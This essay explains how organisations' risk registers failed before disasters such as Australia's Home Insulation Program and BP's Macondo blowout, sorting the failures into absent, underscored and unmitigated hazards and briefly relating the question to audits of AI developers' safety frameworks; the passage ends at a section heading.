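# Absent, underscored or unmitigated: how risk registers failed before disasters, and which failures an audit of an AI developer can detect

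## What a risk register is and what it is supposed to do

A risk register is an organisation's written list of what could go wrong, with a score, an owner and a planned action for each item. Power companies, hospitals, construction firms and national governments all keep one. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows the international standards body ISO in defining it as a "record of information about identified risks". Managers use the register to decide which risks need money and attention first, and later to check whether the planned actions were taken.

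Many organisations that suffered a disaster had written a risk register beforehand. Sometimes the register omitted the hazard, sometimes it rated the hazard too low, and sometimes the entry was right but the organisation did not act on it effectively. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what an entry contains.

### A worked entry

Suppose a company supplies swimming pools from a warehouse with two outdoor tanks. One holds hydrochloric acid and the other sodium hypochlorite, the strong bleach that disinfects pool water. The two liquids release chlorine gas when they mix. Tankers refill both tanks through filling points that stand side by side and take the same hose. The company's register might have this entry:

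| Part of the entry | Chemical store |
|---|---|
| Description | A driver pumps acid into the bleach tank, chlorine spreads through the yard and the warehouse, and several people die |
| Cause | The filling points are adjacent and have identical couplings |
| Likelihood before controls | 3 of 5 (possible) |
| Severity | 5 of 5 (multiple deaths) |
| Score before controls | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Existing controls | Labels on the filling points; an employee meets every driver |
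| Score after controls | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Action | Fit couplings of different shapes, so that the acid hose cannot connect to the bleach tank |
| Cost | £4,000 |
| Owner | Warehouse manager |
| Due date | 30 June |
| Status | Open |

A control is any measure meant to prevent a hazard from causing harm or to limit the harm. The company also needs an action threshold, the score at which its own rules require it to act. In this example the threshold is 8, so the company must act on the entry even with the labels and the escort in place.

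The severity scale comes from a single register that Balfe, Leva and colleagues built with the Irish electricity company ESB for its power stations, described in *Safety Risk Registers* (2014). A minor injury rates 1, one death rates 4 and multiple deaths rate 5. A financial loss above €100 million also rates 5, so managers can compare different kinds of damage. The five likelihood levels, from "rare" to "almost certain", come from HM Treasury's *Orange Book* (2004), an early edition of the British government's guidance on risk.

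HM Treasury's rule is to describe a risk in enough detail to identify a specific impact and a specific action. Its example is a traveller who must reach a meeting by train. "Failure to get there on time" is a bad entry because it only restates the goal in the negative. "Missing the train" is a good one because the traveller can respond by leaving earlier. In the warehouse, "failure to store chemicals safely" would be true but useless, and "chlorine poisoning" would name only the consequence. Describing the mix-up at the filling points would direct attention to the couplings.

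A register can also name an owner who has too little power over the risk. HM Treasury wants the owner to have enough authority to make sure the risk is managed, even if someone else does the work. A warehouse manager who cannot spend £4,000 does not meet that requirement. Balfe and colleagues cite earlier research warning that registers become "tick-box" exercises when the people who fill them in have no real power over the risks.

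Risk register templates differ in what they include. HM Treasury's sample register has columns for the action, target date and owner, but not the cost. NIST's template has fields for cost and status, but the schedule goes in a separate, longer record. Neither has a column for the person who confirmed that the action was completed and that it worked.

### Risk before and after controls

The warehouse entry has two scores because risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the exposure before any action is taken, from residual risk, the exposure that remains afterwards. HM Treasury's definition of residual risk includes the condition "making the assumption that the action is effective", so the 10 in the table is a forecast. It holds as long as the labels stay legible and the employee is present for every delivery.

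This is also why the first score, 15, is worth keeping. Without it, as HM Treasury points out, an organisation does not know how exposed it will be if a control fails. The first score can also reveal waste, since the organisation may not need to spend money on a hazard that was tolerable from the start.

NIST mostly uses a third notion, current risk, reasoning that an organisation will usually have taken at least small steps already. It also allows for a target, the level of risk the organisation wants to reach. With the new couplings, the warehouse might aim for a score of 1 × 5 = 5. A director who mistakes that target for the current risk will think the yard is safe months before the couplings are fitted.

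All the controls in the example reduce the likelihood that the liquids will mix, but if they do mix, the same gas is released. A chlorine alarm and a practised evacuation would reduce the severity, and a fuller entry would include both kinds of control.

### The reasonable worst case

The mistake may cause nothing worse than coughing if the driver stops after a few litres, but it could kill people if the driver keeps pumping. An entry has room for only one severity rating, so whoever writes it has to choose which version to rate. They usually choose the reasonable worst case, a single severe but plausible scenario that represents a whole class of events. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have set aside the highly unlikely extremes.

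An internal guide to Britain's national risk assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains that departments should describe comparably bad cases of their risks so that officials do not compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario, with advice where appropriate from its chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics. Groups of outside and government experts then review the risks that cut across most departments.

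The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines the likelihood score as the chance that the chosen scenario, the reasonable worst case, happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural events, or within two years for deliberate attacks. The bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%. In the 2026 edition, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen has a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest impact rating, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill. The guide adds that the real share could be higher or lower. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, also warns that these scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

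Using one scenario per risk keeps the list short enough to use, but other versions of the event get no score of their own. The Cabinet Office partly addresses this by adding scenarios where a variant would need significantly different planning, so coastal, river and surface-water floods have separate entries. According to the guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, officials record which risks could coincide but score only single events. They also keep some risks off the main list, including those with a yearly chance below about 1 in 100,000, those whose effects resemble those of a more likely risk, and those with too little evidence for an assessment. These go onto a second list of "risks under review".

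### Six steps from the hazard to its prevention

A risk register makes people safer only if they act on it. For the register to prevent the chlorine release, people must identify the hazard and score it, the score must trigger a decision to act, and people must then fund the work, do it and check it.

The first step is to identify risks, and HM Treasury describes two ways to do it. A dedicated team can interview staff throughout the organisation, or each unit can examine its own activities, often in a workshop. HM Treasury recommends doing both, partly because they sometimes produce strikingly different pictures. Balfe and colleagues found it particularly tempting for companies to concentrate on equipment failure, on which they already have plenty of data. They gave ESB ten categories of hazard to work through, including behaviour, poor training, fatigue and events outside the site. Such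 categories help in the warehouse scenario because no tank leaks and no pump breaks, so a team that inspected only the equipment for faults could miss the two couplings.

A risk's score depends on who assigns it. A transformer failure is serious for the power station that can no longer sell its electricity, but it may hardly matter to the company as a whole, because another station can make up the supply. Balfe and colleagues observe that each station also has a reason to exaggerate its risks when investment depends on the ratings. They recommend that specialists who know the whole company review the entries.

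Next, someone compares the score with the action threshold. HM Treasury lists the main responses as tolerating the risk, treating it, transferring it (to an insurer, for example) or ending the activity, as the warehouse would if it stopped stocking acid. For hazards beyond anyone's control, such as severe weather, the response may be a contingency plan. Organisations can also set trigger points at which a manager must pass the risk to the level above. The senior manager may then take charge of it or increase how much risk the junior manager is allowed to accept. Raising that limit can be proper, but it resolves the escalation without reducing the hazard.

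A decision then needs money, people and a date. The UK government's *Orange Book Management of Risk* (2025) lists what an organisation should specify for each chosen action: the reason for choosing it, who approves it, who carries it out, the resources and constraints, the start and finish, the performance measures, and the basis for monitoring. An entry with only "improve couplings" in the action column has almost none of this, so six months later nobody can tell whether the work is late.

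The last step, checking that the control works, is the easiest to skip because the entry already looks finished. The same guidance warns that even a carefully designed control may fail to produce the intended result and may introduce new risks. Suppose the fitters install the new couplings on time, but the tanker drivers carry an adaptor that fits them all because they meet odd couplings everywhere. The register would then list the risk as "closed" even though a driver could still connect the acid hose to the bleach tank. To check the control, someone has to go to the yard and try to make that connection.

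For a register to reduce a hazard, all six steps must succeed. If each step succeeded nine times out of ten, independently of the others, only about 53 hazards in a hundred would get through all six (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). These figures are illustrative, but they show how an organisation can be fairly good at every step and still leave almost half its hazards in place. Real organisations also go back and forth between the steps, and some hazards don't need the register. NIST advises organisations setting up their first register not to wait for it before dealing with obvious problems.

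### The same job under other names

Engineers usually call their versions of a risk register something else. On railway and defence projects, safety engineers keep a hazard log, which lists each hazard, its controls and the evidence that those controls work. The assessors who must accept the system read the log. In a failure mode and effects analysis, design engineers go through a system part by part and record how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. They write it for the reviewers who approve the design. NASA's Space Shuttle programme drew on such analyses for its critical items list, which covered parts whose failure could cause the loss of the vehicle or the mission. Engineers at NASA and its contractors wrote the list, including the reasons for keeping each part in the design, and the programme managers who had to accept the risk read it.

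Public bodies do the same for territories. In the United States, county emergency managers write hazard mitigation plans, which rank local dangers such as floods and wildfires and propose projects to mitigate them. State and federal officials read the plans because approval makes counties eligible for certain federal grants. In Britain, government departments write the classified national assessment for ministers and emergency planners. Its public version, now the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is for resilience professionals, businesses and voluntary organisations. Local forums of emergency services and other bodies in England and Wales were already publishing community registers for their own areas when the Cabinet Office published the first *National Risk Register* in 2008.

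The newest documents related to the risk register are the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, which set out which catastrophic risks a company tracks, at what thresholds it acts, and how. The developer's own staff write them, and regulators, outside researchers and the executives who decide on releases read them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI the stages of risk management that staff at ESB would recognise: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Ziosi and colleagues find that emerging safety practices in AI often fit poorly with established risk management. They also find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems, which is a weakness at the first of the six steps.

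### What an audit is

In an audit, people independent of the work compare what an organisation does or claims with a stated criterion. The 2025 *Orange Book* places audit in a scheme of three lines. In the first, managers own the risks and run the controls. In the second, a group such as a compliance team supports and monitors the managers. In the third, internal auditors, who are independent of both, evaluate how well the whole arrangement works. External auditors and inspectors come from outside the organisation.

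What an auditor can find depends heavily on the criterion. The auditor can confirm that the warehouse reviews its register every quarter by finding four meetings in the minutes, but checking that an acid hose cannot connect to the bleach tank requires trying to connect one. An honest auditor could pass the warehouse on the first criterion and fail it on the second in the same week.

HM Treasury tells reviewers to rely more on independent sources that know the subject, and warns that a large quantity of evidence does not make up for poor quality. A photograph of the couplings in place is stronger evidence than a manager's assurance, and a test is stronger still. But a test requires access to the yard, and an outsider may have only the register.

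After a disaster at an organisation that kept a risk register, the questions are therefore at which of the six steps the register failed and whether an outsider could have detected the failure beforehand.

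## How to tell the three failure types apart

A hazard is absent if it is not in the register, underscored if its rating is too low, and unmitigated if its rating is high enough but no effective action was taken.

These labels are easier to apply than labels for what managers knew, because they describe a document, and on any given day a register either had an entry for a risk or did not. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), the business scholar Max Bazerman describes people who half see a problem but never look further because they are already busy and expect bad news. He thinks the truth in such cases is "often somewhere in the middle" between failing to notice the problem and noticing it but failing to act.

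### Three questions, in order

An investigator first has to identify the register, its owner and the version's date. A company may keep one register for a site and another for the whole group, and both may change every quarter, so "the company knew about the flood risk" is too vague to check. An investigator can check, for example, whether the warehouse manager's site register included the flood risk on 1 August.

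The investigator then asks three questions:

1. Did an entry cover the event in enough detail to point to the precautions it called for? If not, the hazard was **absent**.
2. Was its likelihood or severity rating lower than the evidence of that date supported? If so, the hazard was **underscored**.
3. If the score required action, did the organisation fund the action, finish it and check it? If not, the hazard was **unmitigated**.

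The order matters because nobody can rate a hazard that is not in the register, and a score that is too low may never trigger action. The investigator stops at the first failure, so each event gets one label per register. The label shows where the process first broke down, but not whether the organisation would have handled the later steps any better.

If the score after controls is low only because it includes credit for an unfinished flood gate, the hazard was unmitigated, because the company understood the hazard but lacked the control. A hazard was underscored if its score was too low, even if that score exceeded the action threshold. If the company then failed to act, the investigator should record that failure too, because the company's own rules required action.

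### One flood, three registers

Suppose the swimming pool supplier keeps sacks of chlorine tablets on the ground floor of a warehouse beside a river. The tablets are stable when dry, but when damp they heat up and release chlorine gas. The river overflows and half a metre of water enters the building. It soaks the sacks, which racks would have kept dry, and the gas kills two workers.

The company's action threshold is still 8. On its scale, a likelihood of 3 means a yearly chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. A public flood map, two years old by then, gives the site a yearly chance of 1 in 50. Here are three registers that the company might have had in August:

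| Entry | Score | Action | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather delays deliveries | 4 × 2 = 8 | Sign a contract with a second haulier (done and checked) | Absent |
| River water soaks the chlorine tablets and the gas kills several people | 1 × 5 = 5 | None required | Underscored |
| River water soaks the chlorine tablets and the gas kills several people | 3 × 5 = 15 | Move the tablets onto racks by 30 June (still open) | Unmitigated |

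In the absent case, the company had considered bad weather, spent money on it and done everything its register entry required. But the entry, "severe weather delays deliveries", would not have led anyone to check the sacks on the floor.

In the underscored case, the manager chose a likelihood of 1 because the site had stayed dry for twenty years. That record is weak evidence against the map, because a site with a 1 in 50 chance of flooding each year has about a two in three chance of staying dry for twenty years (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). A likelihood of 3 would have raised the score to 15, and a likelihood of 2 to 10, which is enough to require action.

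In the unmitigated case, the manager described and rated the hazard correctly, but head office postponed buying the racks. The failure would also be unmitigated if the company had bought the racks, closed the entry and never checked whether the racks were being used, while forklift drivers kept leaving new deliveries on the floor.

### Disasters that fall outside the three types

The workers could also have died at a warehouse with a sound register. Suppose the tablets stand on racks two metres high, a supervisor checks them every month, and the best evidence puts the yearly chance of water rising above the racks at 1 in 5,000. The company scores the remaining risk at 1 × 5 = 5 and does nothing more. If the water does rise that high, a fairly scored risk has happened anyway. Offshore engineers accept this sort of risk when they design platforms for extreme waves. The Norwegian Oil and Gas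 Association's *Black Swans* (2017) points out that they can estimate the frequency of such waves well, but that a wave too high for the platform to survive is always possible.

The economist René Stulz argues in *Risk Management Failures* (2008) that a large loss is not by itself evidence that risk management failed. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost more than 70% of its capital in 1998 and needed a $3.65 billion rescue by private financial institutions. He imagines that its managers had faced a 99% chance of gaining 25% over the year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. That would have been an excellent expected return of 0.99 × 25% − 0.01 × 70% = 24.05%. If the managers knew these odds exactly, took the bet and lost, better risk measurement would not have helped them.

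Now suppose the true chance of the loss was 25% and the managers believed it was 1%. The expected return falls to 1.25%, less than investors could have earned from US Treasury bills, so the mistake would have been disastrous. But the fund lost 70% only once, which could have happened whether the chance was 1% or 25%. Stulz concludes that we can learn nothing from the loss about whether the managers made this mistake.

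That conclusion is slightly too strong. A loss is 25 times as likely when its true chance is 25% as when it is 1%, so it is some evidence that a fund misjudged its odds. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence of this kind. How probable a mistake is after a loss depends on how common such mistakes are. If one fund in a hundred had misjudged its odds in this way, a loss would raise the probability that a particular fund was mistaken from 1% to about 20%, and about four in five losing funds would still have measured their risk correctly. Stulz is therefore still right to advise looking for mistakes by examining the information the firm had when it decided and how it used that information.

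Stulz also separates the measurement of a risk from the decision to take it, which belongs to the board and top management. At the end of 1997, Long-Term Capital Management returned about 36% of its capital to investors and financed its trades with more borrowing, which increased both its possible gains and its possible losses. A board can make a similar choice when it sets the action threshold in a risk register. If the warehouse's directors had set the threshold at 20, a correct score of 15 would have required no action. Critics could reasonably call that threshold reckless, but they would be objecting to how much risk the directors accepted. A one-off waiver is different because the company's rules still require action. If the threshold stays at 8 and a manager exempts the flood entry, the hazard is unmitigated.

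A control can also fail after it has been installed and tested. Suppose the company fits a flood gate and tests it every spring, but the seal tears on the night of the flood. This too falls outside the three types if the tests were adequate, though the hazard would have been unmitigated if nobody had tested the gate. To classify the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, an investigator would have to ask about earlier tests of the drilling rig's blowout preventer, whose cutting valve failed to seal the well.

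### Earlier typologies

The threefold division resembles earlier work by Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman who, according to West in *Best In Brief*, proposed that leaders avoid foreseeable disasters through recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Failures in these three tasks correspond roughly to absent, underscored and unmitigated risks. *Risk Management: the Revealing Hand* attributes much the same failures to psychological and social biases, which lead organisations to overlook important risks and to "underestimate and undermanage" those they identify. The ordered questions link these ideas to a dated document and an action threshold, so two investigators with the same papers have a fair chance of reaching the same answer.

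Stulz's list is longer because it follows the work of a bank's risk managers, who measure risks, report them to the leadership and then keep them within agreed limits. It has six failures:

| Failure in Stulz's list | Closest type | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasuring known risks | Underscored | It includes errors about how likely several losses are to occur together |
| Failing to take risks into account | Absent | It includes risks that somebody considered and dismissed as immaterial |
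| Failing to communicate risks to top management | Unmitigated | The people who assessed the risk may have done everything right |
| Failing to monitor risks | Unmitigated | If the danger has grown since the last review, the old score may now be too low |
| Failing to manage risks | Unmitigated | The match is close |
| Using inappropriate risk metrics | Underscored | A narrow metric can also leave a risk out altogether |

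Communication failures are the main category that Stulz treats separately but the three types do not. After the subprime crisis, the Swiss bank UBS told its shareholders that staff had tried several times to present the bank's housing-related exposures internally, but that the reports were too complex, contained outdated data or did not reach the right audience. In the warehouse example, "unmitigated" would cover both a director who refused to buy the racks and a director who never heard about them, although the two cases need different remedies.

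Stulz also distinguishes measuring a risk incorrectly from using the wrong measure. Banks often use value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed only on a given share of days. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of losing more than $100 million in a day. Over 100 trading days it exceeds that figure once, as predicted, but on that day it loses $10 billion. Tests that only count how often losses exceed that figure would find nothing wrong. A company that rated every flood only by the cost of cleaning the floor would have a similar problem, and correcting the arithmetic in one entry would not solve it.

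The second item in Stulz's list, his broadest category, covers risks that a firm knows about and ignores, risks that somebody in the firm knows about but the risk models omit, and risks that are truly unknown. For example, the risk models at the old Union Bank of Switzerland omitted the risks taken by a group of successful traders who used different computers from the rest of the bank. The leadership chose not to disrupt their work by connecting them to the bank's risk system, and the group soon lost a large amount of money. The ordered questions split this item differently, by whether the register had an entry and what score it received.

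In Stulz's view, most unknown risks are harmless omissions, and they count as failures only if managers would have acted differently had they known about them. An asteroid could hit the warehouse, but the company would do nothing about that risk, so no precaution is missing from the register. The first question is about precautions for the same reason, since a register can be complete enough without listing everything that could happen.

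Stulz later changed the list, and the 2009 version summarised in the NC State ERM Initiative's *Six Ways Companies Mismanage Risk* includes concealed risks, which the employees responsible do not report, either deliberately or because the firm's systems do not yet cover them. Under the ordered questions, a concealed hazard would count as absent even though an employee knew about it, because the label depends on whether the register lists the hazard.

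Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, instead sorts disasters by who knew about them. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. He distinguishes three kinds:

- events unknown to everyone
- events unknown to us but known to others
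- events that we know about but judge so unlikely that we do not expect them to happen

A hazard could be absent from the warehouse's register because no chemist had ever thought of it, or because nobody at the warehouse had read the supplier's safety sheet that described it. Aven separates these cases because they call for different measures. Reading the sheet would solve the second, but the first would require new research or a building that can cope with surprises. A known event that the company judged negligible was underscored if the evidence supported a higher rating. If the judgement was fair, the event falls outside the three types.

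Aven's list has no counterpart to unmitigated, because a company that rated the flood at 15 and left the tablets on the floor cannot call the result a surprise. His categories can also overlap, since they depend on whose knowledge counts. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, in a report Aven helped to write, places the attacks of 11 September 2001 among events known to others, because the attackers knew. It also suggests that the attacks could count as events judged negligible, because analysts had considered similar scenarios. Krausmann and Necci, in *Thinking the unthinkable*, object that people sometimes use "black swan" to explain why they could not prevent a technological accident, although such accidents are generally foreseeable.

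*The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) gives a formal treatment that helps with events nobody knew about. It uses *p* for a risk and *Mp* for an institution's relevant stance towards it, such as recognising it or committing to act. One principle is that if *p* is a real risk, then "*p* and not *Mp*" is also a risk, so an institution at risk of a flood is also at risk of a flood it has failed to deal with. The formula can represent either an absent or an unmitigated hazard, depending on what *M* means. Another principle requires that the institution be able to reach *Mp*. For an absent hazard, this suggests asking whether any feasible exercise could have put it on the register. If none could, the hazard still counts as absent, but that is no reason to blame the people who wrote the register.

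### Four choices that change the answer

Two careful investigators who agree on the definitions can still disagree about a disaster because they made different choices about what to read and how strictly to read it.

Two reviewers may classify the same failure differently because they read different registers. Suppose a warehouse that floods belongs to a national chain. The site register has no flood entry, but head office's register lists floods at riverside sites, scores them at 15 and tells every site to raise its chemicals off the floor. Nobody passes the instruction on. The hazard was absent from the site's register and unmitigated in head office's. Similarly, when corroded bolts broke on a Norwegian oil platform, the company's specialists knew about that type of corrosion, but the people who assessed the leaking valve did not. Two registers can also legitimately score the same hazard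 differently. An accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance on one installation has about a 1 in 100 chance of happening somewhere among 100 installations, so a regulator may need to plan for an event that each operator could fairly rate as very unlikely. To find out why nobody took a precaution, it is usually best to start with the register whose owner had the authority and money to take it.

The date matters because both the entries and the evidence change. If the racks take three months to order and install, an entry added in October came too late for the November flood. The investigator should look at the last version that left enough time to act. If the flood map came out only in October, and all earlier evidence suggested the site was safe, a likelihood of 1 was fair in August but too low in October. Until around 1960, specialists accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air,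 because their experiments had used too little gas. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* recounts that by 2007 some geologists suspected that an earthquake in Japan in 869 had been around magnitude 9, well above the maximum of 8.2 then in use. In *Risk science applied to major risk events in history*, Thekdi and Aven (2023) accordingly use the evidence behind the risk assessments made beforehand to judge disasters that people had called unforeseeable. Knowing the outcome makes omissions look more obvious than they were. In an experiment that Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes, 24% of participants who did not know about a flood thought a city should pay for a precaution, compared with 56.9% of those who knew.

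Investigators also have to decide how detailed an entry must be to cover the event. Accepting "something goes wrong at the warehouse" would mean that no hazard was ever absent, while requiring the hour of the flood and the position of each sack would make every hazard absent. Real accidents raise the same difficulty, because a blowout is an obvious entry for an offshore drilling company but the particular combination of failures on the Deepwater Horizon was not. The test of precautions gives a workable middle position. An entry about a burst water pipe that soaks the tablets would cover the river flood despite naming the wrong cause, because the same racks would protect the tablets from both. An entry about a flood that closes the access road would not cover it, because the only precaution it suggests is a different route for the lorries.

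The same test helps when an entry describes a milder version of the event. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives the example of a bus accident, which may be expected to cause a few injuries but could kill many people, and suggests splitting the entry in two. Suppose the warehouse's entry reads "flood water spoils stock", with a severity of 2. If the natural response is to put the stock on racks, the entry covers the event but its severity is too low, so the hazard was underscored. If the natural response is to insure the stock, that would not protect the workers from the gas, so the hazard was absent.

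Finally, someone may have deleted the entry. Suppose the register listed the flood one year and the manager removed it the next. Anyone who reads only the current version will find the hazard absent. An investigator who counts the deleted entry as listed has to ask why it was removed. If the manager decided that floods were too unlikely to include, despite the map, the hazard was underscored. If the manager deleted the entry because the racks were on order, and the supplier later cancelled the order, the hazard was unmitigated. The same question arises when officials move an entry from the main list to a second one, like the British government's "risks under review". Reading only the current version requires just one document, but it treats a considered decision to drop a hazard in the same way as a failure to think of it. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the earlier versions and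 the reason for each deletion.

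## Absent: hazards that were never listed

A hazard can stay off a register in at least four ways. The authors may have limited the register to certain kinds of harm. The organisation may never have done the exercise that would have identified the hazard. People elsewhere may have known about it without the authors hearing of it. Or someone may have raised it and someone else removed it before the final version. Each case calls for a different remedy, but the finished register looks the same in all four, so investigators have to use drafts, minutes and correspondence to find out which one applies.

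### The entry that disappeared from Australia's insulation register

In February 2009, during the global financial crisis, the Australian government promised to pay for ceiling insulation in up to 2.2 million homes. It budgeted A$2.7 billion for the Home Insulation Program, which was to start full operation on 1 July. *The Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2017), a teaching case based largely on evidence from a later royal commission, recounts that two officials in the environment department had two days to design the scheme and were ordered not to consult the industry. At the time, the industry was insulating about 70,000 existing homes a year, and installers in most of the country needed no specific training or licence.

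One product on sale was reflective foil, a sheet of aluminium bonded to paper or plastic, which installers staple to the timbers of a house. A metal staple that pierces a live cable can electrify the sheet and kill the person holding it.

The department heard about this danger early. At a meeting on 18 February 2009, Peter Ruz, a director of a trade association for glass wool and rock wool makers, brought up the deaths of three homeowners in New Zealand in 2007, who had hit live cables while stapling foil under their floors in a similar government scheme. He emailed an official about the deaths the next day. Other warnings followed. The Guardian (2014) reported from the commission's hearings that one warning described dangerous installation practices that killed a young installer, Matthew Fuller, seven months later.

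Kevin Keeffe, the official who chaired the February meeting, told the commission that the New Zealand deaths had not changed the department's guidelines because the homeowners had worked under floors without training or supervision. He said the Australian scheme would cover only ceilings and would use licensed brokers with mandatory training and supervision. He had also worried that manufacturers would use the meeting to attack each other's products. Neither reason was strong. A professional installer had died in similar circumstances in New Zealand two years before the homeowners, and the two companies in Ruz's association also made about 70% of Australia's foil, so they had little to gain from frightening people about it.

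In March the department hired Minter Ellison Consulting to help it write a risk register. Ian Hanger, who led the royal commission, traced how the risk of injury to installers was dropped from the drafts. The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws*, which cites Hanger's 2014 report by page, reports that people at an early departmental workshop had raised the risk and that the consultant, Margaret Coaldrake, included it in her first drafts. It disappeared between 10.54am and 12.05pm on 27 March 2009. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *HIP Royal Commission* calls the removal deliberate, but The Conversation reports only that the risk disappeared and that neither Coaldrake nor the department's staff restored it.

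One possible reason is the register's scope. Coaldrake told the commission that it concerned risks to the Commonwealth, meaning the federal government, "because the Commonwealth cannot manage a risk for someone else". Her view has some merit, since state laws made employers responsible for their workers' safety, and a register full of other people's risks has entries whose owners can do nothing about them. Hanger nevertheless called the view flawed, because the Commonwealth's risks include the safety of citizens who work in its own programme. Unlike any employer, the Commonwealth also decided which products and working methods qualified for its money, and it could have refused to pay for foil fixed with metal staples.

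Four days after the entry disappeared, officials close to the prime minister replaced the brokers with a simpler model in which householders hired any registered installer and the government paid the bill. Keeffe's main reason for discounting the New Zealand deaths had depended on those brokers. The number of installation companies rose from about 200 to 8,359, and many of their workers had never done the job.

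Minter Ellison's *Risk Register* (2009), in the version of 9 April, had 19 entries, of which 11 were extreme before controls and 8 were high. The entry closest to the deaths was number 4:

| Part of the entry | Installation quality and compliance |
|---|---|
| Causes and problems | Poor installations; costly or ineffective compliance; "safety - house fire/damage"; too few auditors |
| Likelihood and consequence | 5 and 5 (extreme) |
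| Expected harm | Repairs, litigation, political fallout and early termination of the scheme, at A$20–50 million |
| Recommended actions | Register installers and check their technical capacity; make them carry insurance; consider making them indemnify the government |
| Effectiveness of the actions | Strong |
| Likelihood and consequence after controls | 3 and 3 (medium), tolerable |

On the test of precautions, electrocution was absent from the register. An official who took the "house fire" entry seriously would have kept insulation away from hot ceiling lights, but the entry gave no reason to switch off the power before entering the roof, or to use plastic staples, which New Zealand had recommended for foil since 2007. Another entry dealt with products that failed safety standards, but foil can meet its standard and still conduct electricity. A Senate committee, in Parliament of Australia's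 *Issues relating to program design and administration*, also observed that the register did not mention electrocution and that entry 4 omitted the most obvious action, training everyone who did the work.

The deleted entry, "injury to installers", might not have passed the test either. It is nearly as vague as "failure to store chemicals safely", and somebody would have needed to ask what could injure installers, which Ruz's email answered. The department's project group met roughly weekly from April with risk management on its agenda, so it would have had many occasions to ask.

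Two other documents complicate the "absent" label. The Senate committee found that versions of the register from July, September and October 2009 included the possibility that "unsafe or incorrectly installed product leads to fire/damage, injury or death". This is hard to reconcile with The Conversation's account, in which the omission lasted until the first death in October. The entry doesn't specify whose injury or death it covers, and the accompanying actions were mostly audits, education and checks on training. An investigator who read it as covering installers would classify the hazard as unmitigated from July, since the rule that every installer be trained took effect only in February 2010. SBS's *Risk to insulation installers rated low* reports that a separate legal risk plan listed the injury or death of installers, with a likelihood of "less than unlikely". The April register still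 matters most, because officials had it while they were choosing the rules for 1 July.

Matthew Fuller, aged 25, died in October 2009. Four installers had died by the time the government ended the scheme on 19 February 2010, three from electrocution and one from heat exhaustion. Climate Control News counts 224 house fires under the scheme. A second article in The Conversation reported Hanger's finding that neither the environment minister, Peter Garrett, nor Mark Arbib, the parliamentary secretary pressing for the July start, had received specific advice about the risk to installers before Fuller's death. Garrett did not receive the register until February 2010.

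Fire was on the register and houses burned anyway, which is a reason to doubt that a fuller register would have been enough. Hanger refused to isolate a single cause. Farnsworth's *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014) lists seven failings that Hanger identified, including the late recognition of the danger to installers, the decision to allow an unsuitable product, and an audit regime that was not working until after the first death. But the cheapest precautions against electrocution required only that someone look for ways an installer could die, not a large budget or a long inquiry.

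### A register for time and money: Macondo

The insulation register listed "safety" among the problems in one entry, but BP's register for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico omitted it. The well blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) found that the register "did not include safety as an element" and dealt only with effects on time and cost.

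A restriction like this can distort a register even when the right events are listed. Suppose an entry describes gas entering the well and rates the event only by the number of days the rig would lose. BP paid about $533,000 a day for the Deepwater Horizon, so a ten-day interruption would cost about $5.3 million in rig hire alone. That figure could justify spending up to a few million dollars on prevention. But the rating leaves out harm to the people on board, so it gives no reason to spend money protecting them, and a slow safety check counts only as a delay.

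The Macondo team made choices that fit this pattern. One concerned centralizers, which hold a steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly. A contractor recommended fitting more of them. John Guide, who managed the well from shore, argued in an email that they might get stuck and would take ten hours to install, which comes to about $222,000 of rig time. The Chief Counsel's team identified nine decisions before the blowout that increased the risk even though a safer alternative was available. Seven saved time, and the effect of the other two on time was unclear. By then the well was at least 38 days behind schedule and had cost more than $142 million, compared with the $96 million originally planned.

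None of this proves that the people involved knowingly traded lives for money. Guide told investigators that delaying the pipe would have brought its own risks, and several staff denied that cost pressure had affected their work. BP also put safety first in staff appraisals, but measured it mainly by recordable injuries, which happen often enough to count. A team can keep an excellent injury record for years while the chance of a blowout rises.

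A better reason to doubt that the register's scope caused the disaster is that the commission's investigators found no sign of the team using the register once drilling began. Almost every decision that may have contributed to the blowout came after that point, so a safety column would probably have made little difference. BP required outside experts to review a well's design before drilling but had no comparable review during it. Its procedure for assessing changes covered departures from the approved well plan but not drilling procedures, including those for closing up the well. The team applied the procedure to three decisions after the Deepwater Horizon took over the well in February.

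Under the test of precautions, the hazard was underscored if an entry pointed to ways of keeping the well under control, and absent if the entries pointed only to ways of avoiding delay. Either way, the register left out the deaths, and an auditor who knew nothing about drilling could have noticed that from the column headings.

### What the contractors knew

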